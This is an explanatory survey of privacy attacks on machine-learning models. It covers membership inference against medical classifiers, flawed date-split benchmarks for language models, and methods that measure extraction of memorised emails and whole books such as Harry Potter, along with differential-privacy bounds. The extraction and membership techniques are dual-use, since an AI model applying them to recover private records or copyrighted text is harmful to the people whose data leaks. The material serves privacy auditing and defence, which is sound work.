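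The experiments agreed well with this for the average record, but extra data protected the most exposed record much less. On a set of tissue images, its β was about 0.27, so halving its advantage would take about 13 times as many examples. Tobaben and colleagues estimated how many examples per class would lower the TPR at an FPR of 10% to the maximum that a DP guarantee with ε = 1 allows. The average record needs about 160, and the most exposed one needs about 7 million, though the second figure extrapolates far beyond the data and is meaningful only as a rough order of magnitude. Models trained from scratch leaked more than the fitted law predicted.

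The law concerns the number of examples per class, so a record from a rare class is at greater risk of exposure even in a large dataset. Earlier studies cited in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) found more exposed records in smaller classes.

### Exposed patients

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, looked for exposed patients in seven medical datasets, including chest X-rays, mammograms, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients and computed an AUC for every record from its IN and OUT bell curves. A patient's score is the highest AUC among their records, because identifying one record is enough to show that the patient was a member.

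Across all records combined, the attack did little better than guessing, but every dataset contained a few patients whom it could identify almost perfectly. Some of these patients stayed exposed even when the attacker knew only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaints and vital signs.

Larger models exposed more people. In a collection of skin photographs, no image had an attack AUC of 0.95 or more with the smallest network, but one in ten did with a large pretrained one. The large network was also considerably better at diagnosis, so a developer who chose a smaller model to remove this exposure would lose diagnostic performance.

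Knolle and colleagues then compared the most exposed 1% of records with the whole dataset. In the emergency records, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were more than twice as common in that 1% as in the dataset. Among the mammograms, images with findings suspicious for cancer were nearly 13 times as common, even though the models had learned to predict only breast density. Small groups tended to be overrepresented, but the correlation with group size was weak to moderate, so rarity probably explains only part of the pattern.

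### The onion effect

A developer who could identify the exposed records might delete them and retrain. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tried this on CIFAR-10 in *The Privacy Onion Effect*. They measured LiRA's accuracy on each of the 50,000 images, removed the 5,000 easiest to attack, and retrained on the other 45,000.

Before the removal, the attack's TPR at an FPR of 0.01% was 1.5% overall and 0.1% among the 45,000 images that would remain. The researchers therefore expected a TPR of about 0.1% after retraining, but it was 0.6%, because removing the most exposed records had made others more exposed.

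They tested several simpler explanations:

- Noisy measurements might have led them to remove the wrong images. But they had trained 200,000 models, and when they split these into two halves, both gave nearly the same list, with 4,974 of the 5,000 images in common.
- A smaller dataset might expose everyone more. But removing 5,000 random images barely changed the attack's success.
- The model might have a fixed capacity for memorising, which the removal freed up. If so, adding 5,000 new outliers should have used it up again. Adding mislabelled images from CIFAR-100 did not protect the remaining images.
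- Duplicates can hide one another, but the effect persisted after the researchers removed 5,275 duplicated images.

The near-perfect agreement between the two halves also helps explain why Jebreel and Sánchez found unstable lists. Their lists depended on a single detection among 128 models. An average over 100,000 models is very stable, but hardly anyone has the resources to train that many.

Carlini and colleagues conclude that ordinary records become outliers when the more extreme outliers near them are removed. They chose ten images that had become much easier to attack after all 5,000 exposed images were removed, which raised the average membership advantage on the ten from 0.42 to 0.80. For each of the ten, removing only the 25 images that influenced it most produced more than half of that increase. For ten randomly chosen images, removing the 25 most influential raised the advantage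 only from 0.34 to 0.42, so the effect is concentrated in images that were already near-outliers.

Deletion is a poor defence because other patients may become exposed when some withdraw their consent and the hospital retrains without them. An attacker could exploit this by submitting deletion requests for the records around a chosen person. A per-record result applies only to the exact dataset tested, so the hospital would need to test again after each round of withdrawals.

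### The cost of per-record estimates

Training the 200,000 models for the onion experiment took about 1,000 GPU hours, at 16 seconds per model, which was possible only because CIFAR-10 images are tiny. Knolle and colleagues' method needs far fewer models, 200 per dataset, because it fits bell curves instead of counting rare false positives. Their whole study took an estimated 900 GPU hours.

The method that needs less computation relies on the per-record AUC, which can miss a leak that happens only occasionally. A record that is perfectly identifiable in 5% of the models trained on it, and looks like a non-member in the rest, has an AUC of only 0.525. Jälkö and colleagues accept this weakness but still consider the per-record AUC a practical measure of the worst individual risk.

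The medical scores may also be somewhat too high. Each model trained on half of the available patients, and Jälkö and colleagues found that a shared pool of records inflates AUCs under that condition. Taking the highest score among each patient's images raises the results further. With 200 models, the standard error for a record that leaks nothing is about 0.04, so a patient with 20 images could reach about 0.57 by luck. Neither error looks large enough to give a safe patient an AUC above 0.95.

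Dorseuil and colleagues compute a score from the last layer of a single trained model, without retraining, using the same quantities as in their regression formula. In their tests, the score was better than the training loss or the size of the gradient at identifying the records that were most exposed to shadow-model attacks. It ranks records but does not estimate a TPR, so it suits a first pass that selects a short list for measurements that need more computation. It could also help a tester choose canaries.

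### Whether canaries resemble real people

Jälkö and colleagues object that real records may be more or less exposed than the canaries, and Aerni and colleagues observe both cases in their experiments.

Canaries can understate the risk when the tester picks the wrong kind. Self-supervised encoders ignore labels, so an attack on the encoder detects mislabelled images no more easily than ordinary ones. A tester who used only mislabelled images would have missed most of the leakage that the ImageNet canaries revealed. Aerni and colleagues chose their canaries by reasoning about each defence, and they describe finding the strongest canaries systematically as an open problem. A developer who knows which canaries the tester will use could also tune the defence to them.

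Canaries can overstate the risk when no real record is as strange. An ImageNet photograph with a random label, for example, would be unusual in CIFAR-10. The SELENA canaries are closer to reality, since the researchers found real pairs of near-duplicate images with different labels, including two very similar birds, one of them labelled "airplane". They found no pairs in which both images were mislabelled, so they treat the 99.7% result as a less realistic case.

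In an undefended model, the mislabelled images behaved almost exactly like the most exposed real image, which is good evidence that canaries are realistic. Nobody has made the same check for the five defences, which would require training thousands of models with each one. A hospital that has tested a defence with canaries knows how well it protects a misdiagnosed or very unusual patient, but would need per-record estimates for its actual patients to find out whether its records include one.

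## Language models: membership tests and counts of extracted text

Most of the attacks described so far targeted classifiers. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, and writes text by repeating that step. Its loss on a passage is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The low-loss attack therefore also works on language models, where it flags passages with low loss as likely training data. But a language model can also write out a training passage word for word, so researchers measure its leakage both by testing for membership and by counting the text they can extract.

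### Attacks without shadow models

Training LiRA's shadow models takes about a day for a small image classifier, but almost no one can train them for a large language model. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) still identifies retraining as the main obstacle to routine audits with such attacks. Outsiders often could not retrain a commercial model whatever their budget, because developers rarely publish their training data or exact methods. Using somebody else's model instead also works poorly, because it should have been trained on the same kind of text but different documents, and most developers collect their text from the same web.

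Researchers have therefore relied on cheaper scores. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, compared five of them:

- The loss attack flags passages with a low loss.
- The reference attack subtracts another language model's loss on the passage, to allow for text that any model would find easy.
- The zlib attack divides the loss by the passage's size after ordinary file compression, which allows for repetitive text.
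- The neighbourhood attack replaces a few words and compares the loss on the original with the average loss on the altered copies.
- The Min-K% attack looks only at the tokens that the model found least likely.

The main targets were the Pythia models, an open family with up to 12 billion weights, trained on a public text collection called the Pile. The non-members came from the Pile's randomly chosen test set. No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any kind of text except GitHub code, where the best AUC for the largest model was 0.69.

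Duan and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that the training data was enormous and each model went through it only about once, so a single document left little trace. In another family of models, trained with varying numbers of passes, the attacks did steadily better with each extra pass. The second is that non-members share much of their text with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a non-member from Wikipedia also appeared in the training data, as did 76.9% of those in a non-member from GitHub. The label "non-member" means little for a file that mostly appears in the training data in pieces.

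### Benchmarks split by date

Other researchers had reported much better results for similar attacks, with AUCs of up to 0.88, but they had chosen their non-members differently. Because most developers keep their training data secret, these researchers used pages that the developer had probably trained on as members, and pages that appeared after the developer had stopped collecting data as non-members.

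Duan and colleagues tried this on the 12-billion-weight Pythia model. The table gives AUCs for Wikipedia articles, where the members are from before March 2020 and only the choice of non-members changes.

| Attack | Random test-set articles | Test-set articles with little overlap | Articles from August 2023 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.666 | 0.680 |
| Reference | 0.579 | 0.677 | 0.796 |
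| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.644 | 0.719 |
| Zlib | 0.524 | 0.631 | 0.607 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.520 | 0.612 | 0.626 |

The model leaks exactly as much in the last column as in the first. The attacks look stronger because new articles mention people and events absent from the training data, which raises the model's loss on them. The middle column shows a similar effect without any difference in date, because Duan and colleagues kept only the non-members least like the training data, those that shared at most 20% of their seven-word sequences with it.

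A false positive rate measured on non-members newer than the training data can be badly wrong. Suppose a tester sets the threshold so that it flags only 1% of articles from 2023. The threshold may mostly separate old text from new, in which case an article from 2019 that the developer never used would have much more than a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged. To avoid this, the non-members have to be chosen at random from the same source as the members.

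One way to check a benchmark is to see how well somebody can do without the model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built "blind" attacks, which look only at the text and never query any model. They beat the best published attack on all eight benchmarks that they examined, though on some by a hair. Six of the eight were:

| Benchmark | Measure | Best published attack | Blind attack |
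|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia events) | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (book excerpts) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one later month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, two neighbouring months | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (captioned images) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |

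Simple blind attacks worked well on WikiMIA, whose members date from before 2017 and non-members from 2023 onwards. Checking whether a passage mentioned a date in 2023 or later gave a TPR of 52.3%, and a classifier trained on word counts reached 94.7%. For the first arXiv benchmark, Das and colleagues guessed "member" whenever a paper cited nothing from 2022 or later, and had no false positives. Even a one-month gap left detectable differences, since papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain "GPT-4" or a template name for a conference with a March deadline.

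Most of the blind attacks had the advantage of learning from labelled examples of both groups. Their success doesn't prove that the published attacks detected nothing. But if a tester can match or beat a score without using the model, that score is no evidence that the model leaks.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, independently reached the same conclusion. Their classifier, which only counts common words, had an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA and 0.94 on BookMIA. The Gutenberg benchmark matched books by original publication year to prevent this problem, but the classifier still had an AUC of 0.997, largely because Project Gutenberg had changed the standard notes at the beginning and end of its files. Cutting 10% from each end of the files lowered the AUC only to 0.889, because books digitised later contained less old formatting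 and fewer slurs.

On random splits of the Pile, the same classifier had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.55, about what a fair benchmark should give. Cleaning the splits could unbalance them, however. Deleting every non-member with more than 20% overlap, as in Duan and colleagues' stricter test, raised the classifier's AUC to 0.86 for GitHub and 0.78 for medical papers. Milder cleaning, with GitHub left out, kept members and non-members balanced. On that version, five newer attacks that had supposedly improved on older ones did no better than chance against a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights.

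A tester should therefore run a blind classifier before any attack. A high AUC disqualifies the benchmark. An AUC near 0.5 is reassuring but not conclusive, because a better classifier might find a difference that word counts miss. Meeus and colleagues prefer to prevent the problem, above all by having developers set aside a random test set before training. Where that isn't possible, a tester can insert random unique sequences into the training data or fine-tune the model on a random part of a smaller dataset.

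### Strong attacks with random membership

Hayes and colleagues, whose comparison of LiRA and RMIA appeared earlier, fully controlled membership by training all the models themselves. They trained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with between 10 million and about 1 billion weights. For each experiment, they took a pool of web documents and trained every model on a random half of it, so members and non-members differed only by chance. They then ran LiRA with 128 shadow models, because using 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%.

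To imitate normal practice, they gave each model about 20 tokens of training text per weight and went through the text once.

| Weights in the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

Membership attacks on pretrained language models can therefore work, and earlier attacks failed partly because they were weak. But even an attacker with 128 matching shadow models never reached an AUC of 0.7 under these conditions, and an outsider would probably do worse. Each model was trained on half of a shared pool, a design that Jälkö and colleagues found can inflate the AUC.

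The AUC rises and falls with model size for no clear reason. Hayes and colleagues had expected it to stay about level because they increased the training text in proportion to model size. When they held the text fixed at about 8.3 million documents, larger models consistently leaked more. The largest model in the table is tiny by today's standards, and the irregular trend is a poor basis for predicting how well LiRA would work against a model hundreds of times larger.

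Repeating the training text had a clearer effect. A model with 44 million weights had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through its training text. A model of the same design, trained twice on half as much text for the same total amount of training, had an AUC of 0.744. For a model with 140 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first of ten passes to 0.797 after the last. Documents used late in training were easier to identify than those used early, and longer documents were often easier to identify than shorter ones.

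Fine-tuned models are more exposed, partly because a developer trains them further on a much smaller dataset, often with several passes. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 on six datasets, against 0.754 for the best earlier attack. On one of them, a set of web samples, the new attack found 19.8% of members at an FPR of 1%, about twice as many as the next best attack. At an FPR of 0.1%, it found only 2.6% of members in a set of educational texts, against 0.7% for the next best. Attacks that used no reference model had AUCs of about 0.6. An attacker who has the model from before fine-tuning can use it as the reference, an option that attackers on pretrained models lack.

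Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership tests on language models succeed only when the tester presents many documents together. Suppose member and non-member scores follow bell curves of equal width, and a test has an AUC of 0.55 on a single document, barely better than chance. Averaging the scores of 100 independent documents that are either all members or all non-members raises the AUC to about 0.90. But averaging strengthens every consistent difference between the groups, so a difference in date or style too small to matter for one document would produce the same rise without any leakage.

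### Membership tests as evidence of training

Writers and publishers who sue AI companies want to show that a developer trained on their work. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that membership tests are unsuited to this. Convincing evidence needs a low FPR, which here is the chance that the test would flag the work if the developer had not trained on it. Measuring that chance directly requires retraining the model many times without the work, and a plaintiff suing over a commercial model lacks the data, the training method and the money to do so.

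Testing the one existing model on many other texts does not measure the false positive rate (FPR) for a particular work. Zhang and colleagues imagine a work on which half of all possible models would have a low loss even if they had not trained on it, while every other text gets a high loss unless the model trained on it. A plaintiff who checks the test on those other texts sees no false positives and reports an FPR of zero, although the true FPR for this work is 50%.

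Plaintiffs could look for better comparison texts, but each option has a flaw. Later texts differ in date and topic. Texts from just before and after the developer's cutoff date are more alike, but they can support a claim only about works from that short period, and the developer may have collected that source a year before the cutoff. A newspaper could compare its published article with unpublished drafts, but the final version usually differs in quality, and publishing it changes what other web pages say.

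Their example of that last problem is Harry Potter. Suppose that J.K. Rowling had picked the hero's name at random and could equally have chosen Leo Osborne. A developer then removes every excerpt of the books from the training data. The model will still assign a much higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because its training data includes reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles about him. A test that compared the two names would wrongly indicate that the model had trained on the books.

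Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence instead:

- **A random canary.** Before publishing, the owner picks a meaningless string at random from a large set and hides it in the work. If the model ranks that string far above the others in the set, chance is a poor explanation. The string must be meaningless, so that nobody quotes it or writes about it.
- **A watermark.** The owner publishes text that favours certain words, chosen with a secret random key. A model that trains on enough of it picks up the preference, and a standard statistical test can detect this in the model's writing. Text with a watermark can be as little as 5% of the training data and still leave a detectable trace.
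- **Verbatim extraction.** The model reproduces a long, distinctive passage from a prompt that does not contain it. If a prompt has a huge number of plausible continuations, a model that had never met the passage would almost certainly write something else.

The first two require planning before publication, so they can't help the owner of a work that is already on the web. Extraction needs no preparation, but its FPR depends on how many continuations were plausible, which nobody can count. Zhang and colleagues rely on that number being astronomically large. Extraction also shows only that the words were in the training data, possibly as a quotation on someone else's page.

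The argument concerns proving what a model was trained on when outsiders cannot repeat its training. Zhang and colleagues do not object to membership tests in which the tester controls the training, as in Hayes and colleagues' experiments or in audits of differential privacy. A suspicious score could still be a reasonable ground for asking a developer to open its records, but it does not come with an error rate that a court could rely on.

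### Exposure

The random canary has a longer history as a measure of leakage. Carlini, Liu and colleagues proposed inserting canaries into a language model's training data and ranking them against the alternatives in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). Their measure, exposure, expresses the rank on a logarithmic scale. If R is the set of strings that the tester could have chosen and s is the one actually inserted,

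$$\text{exposure}(s) = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}(s)$$

where |R| is the number of strings in the set. The rank is 1 if the model finds s more likely than every other string in R.

In the sentence "The customer's reference is 456-844-200," the nine-digit number has a billion possible values. The tester draws one at random, inserts the sentence with that number into the training data, trains the model, and then computes the model's loss on the sentence with each possible number. Sorting the losses gives the inserted number's rank.

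| Rank of the true number | Exposure | Chance of ranking this high without training on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 bits | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 19.9 bits | 1 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 bits | 1 in 1,000 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 bit | 1 in 2 |

The last column follows from the random draw. If the model never trained on the number, the number is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance of a rank of k or better is k divided by a billion. The chance that a non-member has an exposure of e bits or more is therefore at most 2 to the power −e. This holds for any model, with no retraining, because the tester draws the number at random. Zhang and colleagues use this fact to bound the FPR of their canary test.

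Exposure also determines how many guesses an attacker needs when trying numbers from most to least likely under the model. With an exposure of 29.9 bits, the first guess is right. With 10 bits, the tester has good evidence that the canary was a member, but the attacker would need about a million guesses to reach it. That is nearly as safe as no leak for the password to an account that locks after five attempts, but it may not be for a card number that the attacker can check automatically.

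Scoring a billion sentences is slow, so a tester can rank the canary against a random sample of alternatives. The sample size limits how strong the evidence can be. If the canary beats a million random alternatives, the chance of that without training on the canary is about 1 in a million, whatever its true rank among the billion.

Exposure describes only the inserted canary. Real reference numbers in the training data might appear more than once or in a more predictable context, and either difference could make them easier or harder to recover.

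### Extraction from a prefix

To measure the extraction of real text, testers usually give the model the first part of a passage from its training data (the prefix) and check whether it continues with the second part (the suffix). Each part is commonly 50 tokens long. In the standard version, the model always picks the most likely next token (greedy decoding). A passage counts as extracted if the output matches the suffix exactly, and the extraction rate is the share of tested passages that are extracted.

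Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, found that the greedy test can miss passages that users would see often. In one example, the model's most likely token matched the true suffix for 36 tokens in a row, but the next true token was only its second most likely, so greedy decoding diverged from the suffix and never returned to it. Language models are ordinarily used with some randomness, and with a common setting that samples from the 40 most likely tokens, the model produced the entire suffix 16.2% of the time.

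They therefore measure the probability itself. For a passage z with a prefix of a tokens and a suffix of k tokens, it is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token in turn:

$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+k} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

The tester can calculate this in one pass over the passage, without generating any text. The chance that n independent tries all fail is (1 − p_z)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success reaches p when

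$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues call such a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable. In the example above, four tries give at least a 50% chance of extraction and 14 give a 90% chance. If p_z were 0.1%, the same chances would take 693 and 2,302 tries.

Extracting a long suffix by luck is very unlikely. Even if a model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, the probability of sampling a 50-token suffix exactly is only 0.5%.

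Pythia models were tested on 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, a public archive of company emails that is part of the Pile. For the model with 2.8 billion weights, the greedy extraction rate was 1.3%, but 9.04% of the emails were extractable given enough tries. For the model with 12 billion weights, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The higher figures are upper limits because the random setting picks only from the top 40 tokens at each step, and a passage that needs any other token can't appear however often the user tries.

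The greedy rate can also overestimate how much a user can extract in a few tries. With the smaller model, a user needed more than 17 tries before the number of emails with an even chance of extraction matched the greedy count. The two measures can rank models differently. Pythia with 1 billion weights had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo, a model of similar size also trained on the Pile, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate for every number of tries.

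With enough tries, a model might produce a passage by chance, so these counts need non-members as controls, just as membership tests do. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues used emails from a separate spam collection. In 500,000 tries, 0.3% of these emails had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails. The gap is wide enough to show that the model had memorised most of the extracted emails. This control is weaker than a random split of one source would be, because the spam and Enron's office correspondence came from different sources.

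Counting only exact matches also underestimates how much text can be extracted. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) count outputs that differ from the true suffix by at most a few tokens. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 produced the exact suffix 14% of the time, but that suffix and two close variants together accounted for 36%. There are more than a trillion ways to change two tokens in a 50-token suffix, too many to add up their probabilities one by one. Sampling is also slow, since a reliable estimate for a rarely extracted passage takes about 100,000 samples. The researchers instead search for the most likely continuations and add up the probabilities of those close enough to the true suffix. This gives a guaranteed lower limit on the probability of extraction, using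 about as much computing as 20 samples.

With this method, the extraction rate of OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion weights, rose from 1.42% to 2.57% on Wikipedia. For some passages, the probability of extraction rose from zero to over 85%. A developer who reports only exact matches could therefore miss passages that the model would reproduce in most attempts with a small difference, such as a misplaced comma.

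Membership tests can also miss lightly edited copies of training text. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in members with others of similar meaning and set a threshold that flagged 10% of real non-members. At that threshold, the reference attack flagged only 8.2% of the altered Wikipedia members and 4.0% of the altered arXiv members. It therefore flagged the edited copies less often than text the model had never trained on, although the copies reveal nearly the same information as the originals.

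### Whole books

An average rate can hide one badly exposed work, just as an average TPR can hide one exposed patient. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. The researchers slid a 100-token window along each book, ten characters at a time, and computed p_z at each position. This gave about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*.

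Coverage is the share of a book's characters that lie inside at least one suffix with a probability above a chosen level. The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, which makes the Llama models. All three models were trained on Books3.

| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
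| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion weights | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion weights | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia, 12 billion weights | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia, 12 billion weights | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

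Llama 3.1's average extraction rate on random passages from Books3 was about 0.6%. But the researchers recovered a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of *Harry Potter* from only its opening words, and the copy scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They describe this as an extreme case, and most models had memorised little of most books. Opposing sides in a lawsuit could therefore accurately cite the same model, one for the 0.6% average and the other for *Harry Potter*.

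Half of the 200 books were chosen at random. The other half included plaintiffs' works and popular titles suspected of being memorised, so the share of heavily memorised books in the sample is not a reliable estimate of the share in Books3 as a whole.

Coverage depends on the length of the prefix. Llama 3.1 reproduced about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. The low figure for a book in the table is therefore partly a result of the test's settings. For some books, almost no text could be extracted even with long prefixes, but anyone who claims that a model "has not memorised" a work should report how extensively they tried to extract it.

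Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if p_z is at least 0.1%, and they checked this threshold with two controls. They first tested Llama 3.1 on a novel from 2025, which was too recent to be in its training data. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage had a probability as high as 1 in 10¹⁵. They also tested Phi 4, which did not train on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It reproduced only a few famous passages that the book quotes, such as verses from the King James Bible and lines from a speech by Barack Obama. The model had memorized these passages, but almost certainly from other sources.

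These counts give a leaked copyright notice the same weight as a leaked home address. They also assume that someone already has the start of the passage, which a copyright owner does but a stranger looking for secrets may not. A test that looks for 50 tokens in a row is also poorly suited to detecting leaked phone numbers, which are much shorter. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues tested phone numbers that appeared repeatedly in the Pile and found that those that occurred more often were easier to extract. They recommend measuring sensitive types of text separately.

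### Why the two measures disagree

A membership score can be a poor estimate of extraction risk. Hayes and colleagues tested this on the model with 140 million weights that had trained once on about 7 million documents. Of the 1,000 documents with the highest LiRA scores, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected from guessing, since half of the pool were members. None of the 713 was extractable in practice. The easiest to extract had a p_z of about 1 in 100,000, so an attacker who already had its first 50 tokens would need about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of getting the next 50.

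LiRA responds to how much training on a document changes its probability, however small that probability is, while extraction needs the probability itself to be high. Suppose that models give each token of some 50-token suffix a probability of 20% if they have not trained on it, and 30% if they have. Training then makes the suffix more than 600 million times as likely, which is excellent evidence of membership if the shadow models agree closely with one another. But the suffix's probability is still only about 7 in 10²⁷, so sampling from the model will practically never produce it.

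A model can also reproduce a text even when a membership test detects nothing. A model trained on hundreds of websites containing a famous psalm may give each token of the psalm a probability of 99%, so that it writes out 50 tokens correctly about 60% of the time. Adding one more website with the same psalm to the training data makes almost no difference. LiRA would therefore detect no leakage about that website, which is the correct result because the site's owner has lost no privacy.

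The experiment covers one small model after a single training pass, and such a model memorises little. In a model like Llama 3.1, which can reproduce whole books, the most confidently identified members might well include extractable ones. Still, the result shows that a developer cannot use a membership test in place of an extraction test, or the other way round. A low extraction rate does not rule out an attacker confirming that a particular patient's letter was in the data, and a successful membership attack does not mean that the model will reproduce the letter.

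## What a differential privacy guarantee says about attacks

The attacks and extraction tests described so far measure what someone has managed to get out of a model. If the developer trained the model with differential privacy, a short calculation from ε and δ gives limits on the TPR, membership advantage and precision of every possible attack.

### From ε and δ to error rates

Fix one record, and let D be a training dataset that contains it and D′ the same dataset without it. An attacker examines the trained model and answers "member" or "non-member". In the definition of DP, take S to be the set of models that lead this attacker to answer "member". The probability that training on D produces a model in S is then the attack's TPR for that record, and the probability that training on D′ does so is its FPR. The definition becomes

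$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$$

The same argument works for the models that lead to the answer "non-member", with D and D′ swapped:

$$1 - \text{FPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,(1 - \text{TPR}) + \delta$$

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker who wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can catch at most 0.27% of members. By the second inequality, an attacker who misses only 0.1% of members can rule out at most 0.27% of non-members.

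In statistical terms, the attacker is testing the hypothesis that the record was absent, so the FPR is the level of the test and the TPR is its power. Wasserman and Zhou (2008), in *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy*, proved the first inequality for δ = 0, showing that no test at level γ has power above γe^ε, even if the tester knows the release procedure and the distribution of the data. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, covered δ > 0 and proved the converse, that a procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if every attack on every pair of neighbouring datasets obeys both inequalities.

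These rates are defined for a single record over many possible training runs, so "name and shame" could satisfy the first inequality only with δ = 1. Privacy audits use the inequalities in reverse to get a lower bound on ε.

### Advantage and belief

Adding the two inequalities gives a limit on membership advantage. Moving the error terms to one side and summing,

$$(1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,(\text{FPR} + 1 - \text{TPR}) \ge 2(1-\delta)$$

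and since the advantage is TPR − FPR,

$$\text{advantage} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}$$

*Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020) proves this limit both for an attacker who knows every record but one and for the membership game that Yeom and colleagues defined. Yeom and colleagues had proved a looser limit, e^ε − 1, for δ = 0. That limit also follows from the first inequality alone if we set the FPR to its maximum, 1, although an attack with an FPR of 1 has no advantage. At ε = 0.5 the older limit is 0.65 and the newer one is 0.24. Once ε passes about 0.69, the older limit exceeds 1, the largest possible advantage, and so no longer restricts the attack.

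The guarantee also limits how far an attacker's beliefs can move. A flag multiplies the odds of membership by TPR/FPR, and when δ = 0 that ratio cannot exceed e^ε, so

$$\text{odds after the attack} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{odds before the attack}$$

The odds also cannot fall by more than the same factor, so when ε is small, an attacker cannot become confident that somebody was absent. Humphries and colleagues showed that the limit holds for an attacker who uses the whole model and not just a yes-or-no answer, provided the records are independent of one another.

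| ε (with δ = 0) | e^ε | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest advantage | Highest precision, base rate 50% | Highest precision, base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.11% | 0.05 | 52% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.27% | 0.46 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.74% | 0.76 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 5.5% | 0.96 | 98% | 36% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 0.999 | 99.97% | 97% |

An ε of 1 leaves an attacker little chance of identifying anyone with confidence. An ε of 8 excludes almost nothing.

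A δ above zero matters mostly at very low FPRs. With ε = 1, increasing δ from zero to one in 100,000 barely changes the highest possible TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, but raises it from 0.0027% to 0.0037% at an FPR of 0.001%. At an FPR of zero, the attacker may identify a share δ of members with certainty. The limit on belief can therefore fail, but δ controls the probability of that happening.

Models trained with an ε of at least 8 often resist attacks in practice, and the last row of the table doesn't explain why. One reason may be that the guarantee covers an attacker who already knows all the other training records. Real attackers usually know much less, as *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) argues. The other reason is that a single pair of ε and δ describes most training procedures poorly.

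### Trade-off functions and Gaussian DP

Suppose a hospital publishes one bit indicating whether a certain patient was in its data, but flips the bit with a probability of about 1 in 3,000. This satisfies DP with ε = 8 and δ = 0, yet anyone who reads the bit knows the answer almost for certain. A DP-SGD training run may also have ε = 8, with δ = 1/100,000. These two values alone do not rule out that the run reveals as much as the hospital's bit.

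What separates them is the rest of the curve. A procedure usually satisfies a whole range of pairs, with a smaller ε available at the price of a larger δ. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* describes the same information through the trade-off function f, where f(α) is a lower limit on the false-negative rate of any attack whose FPR is α. The highest possible TPR at that FPR is 1 − f(α). A single pair gives the function

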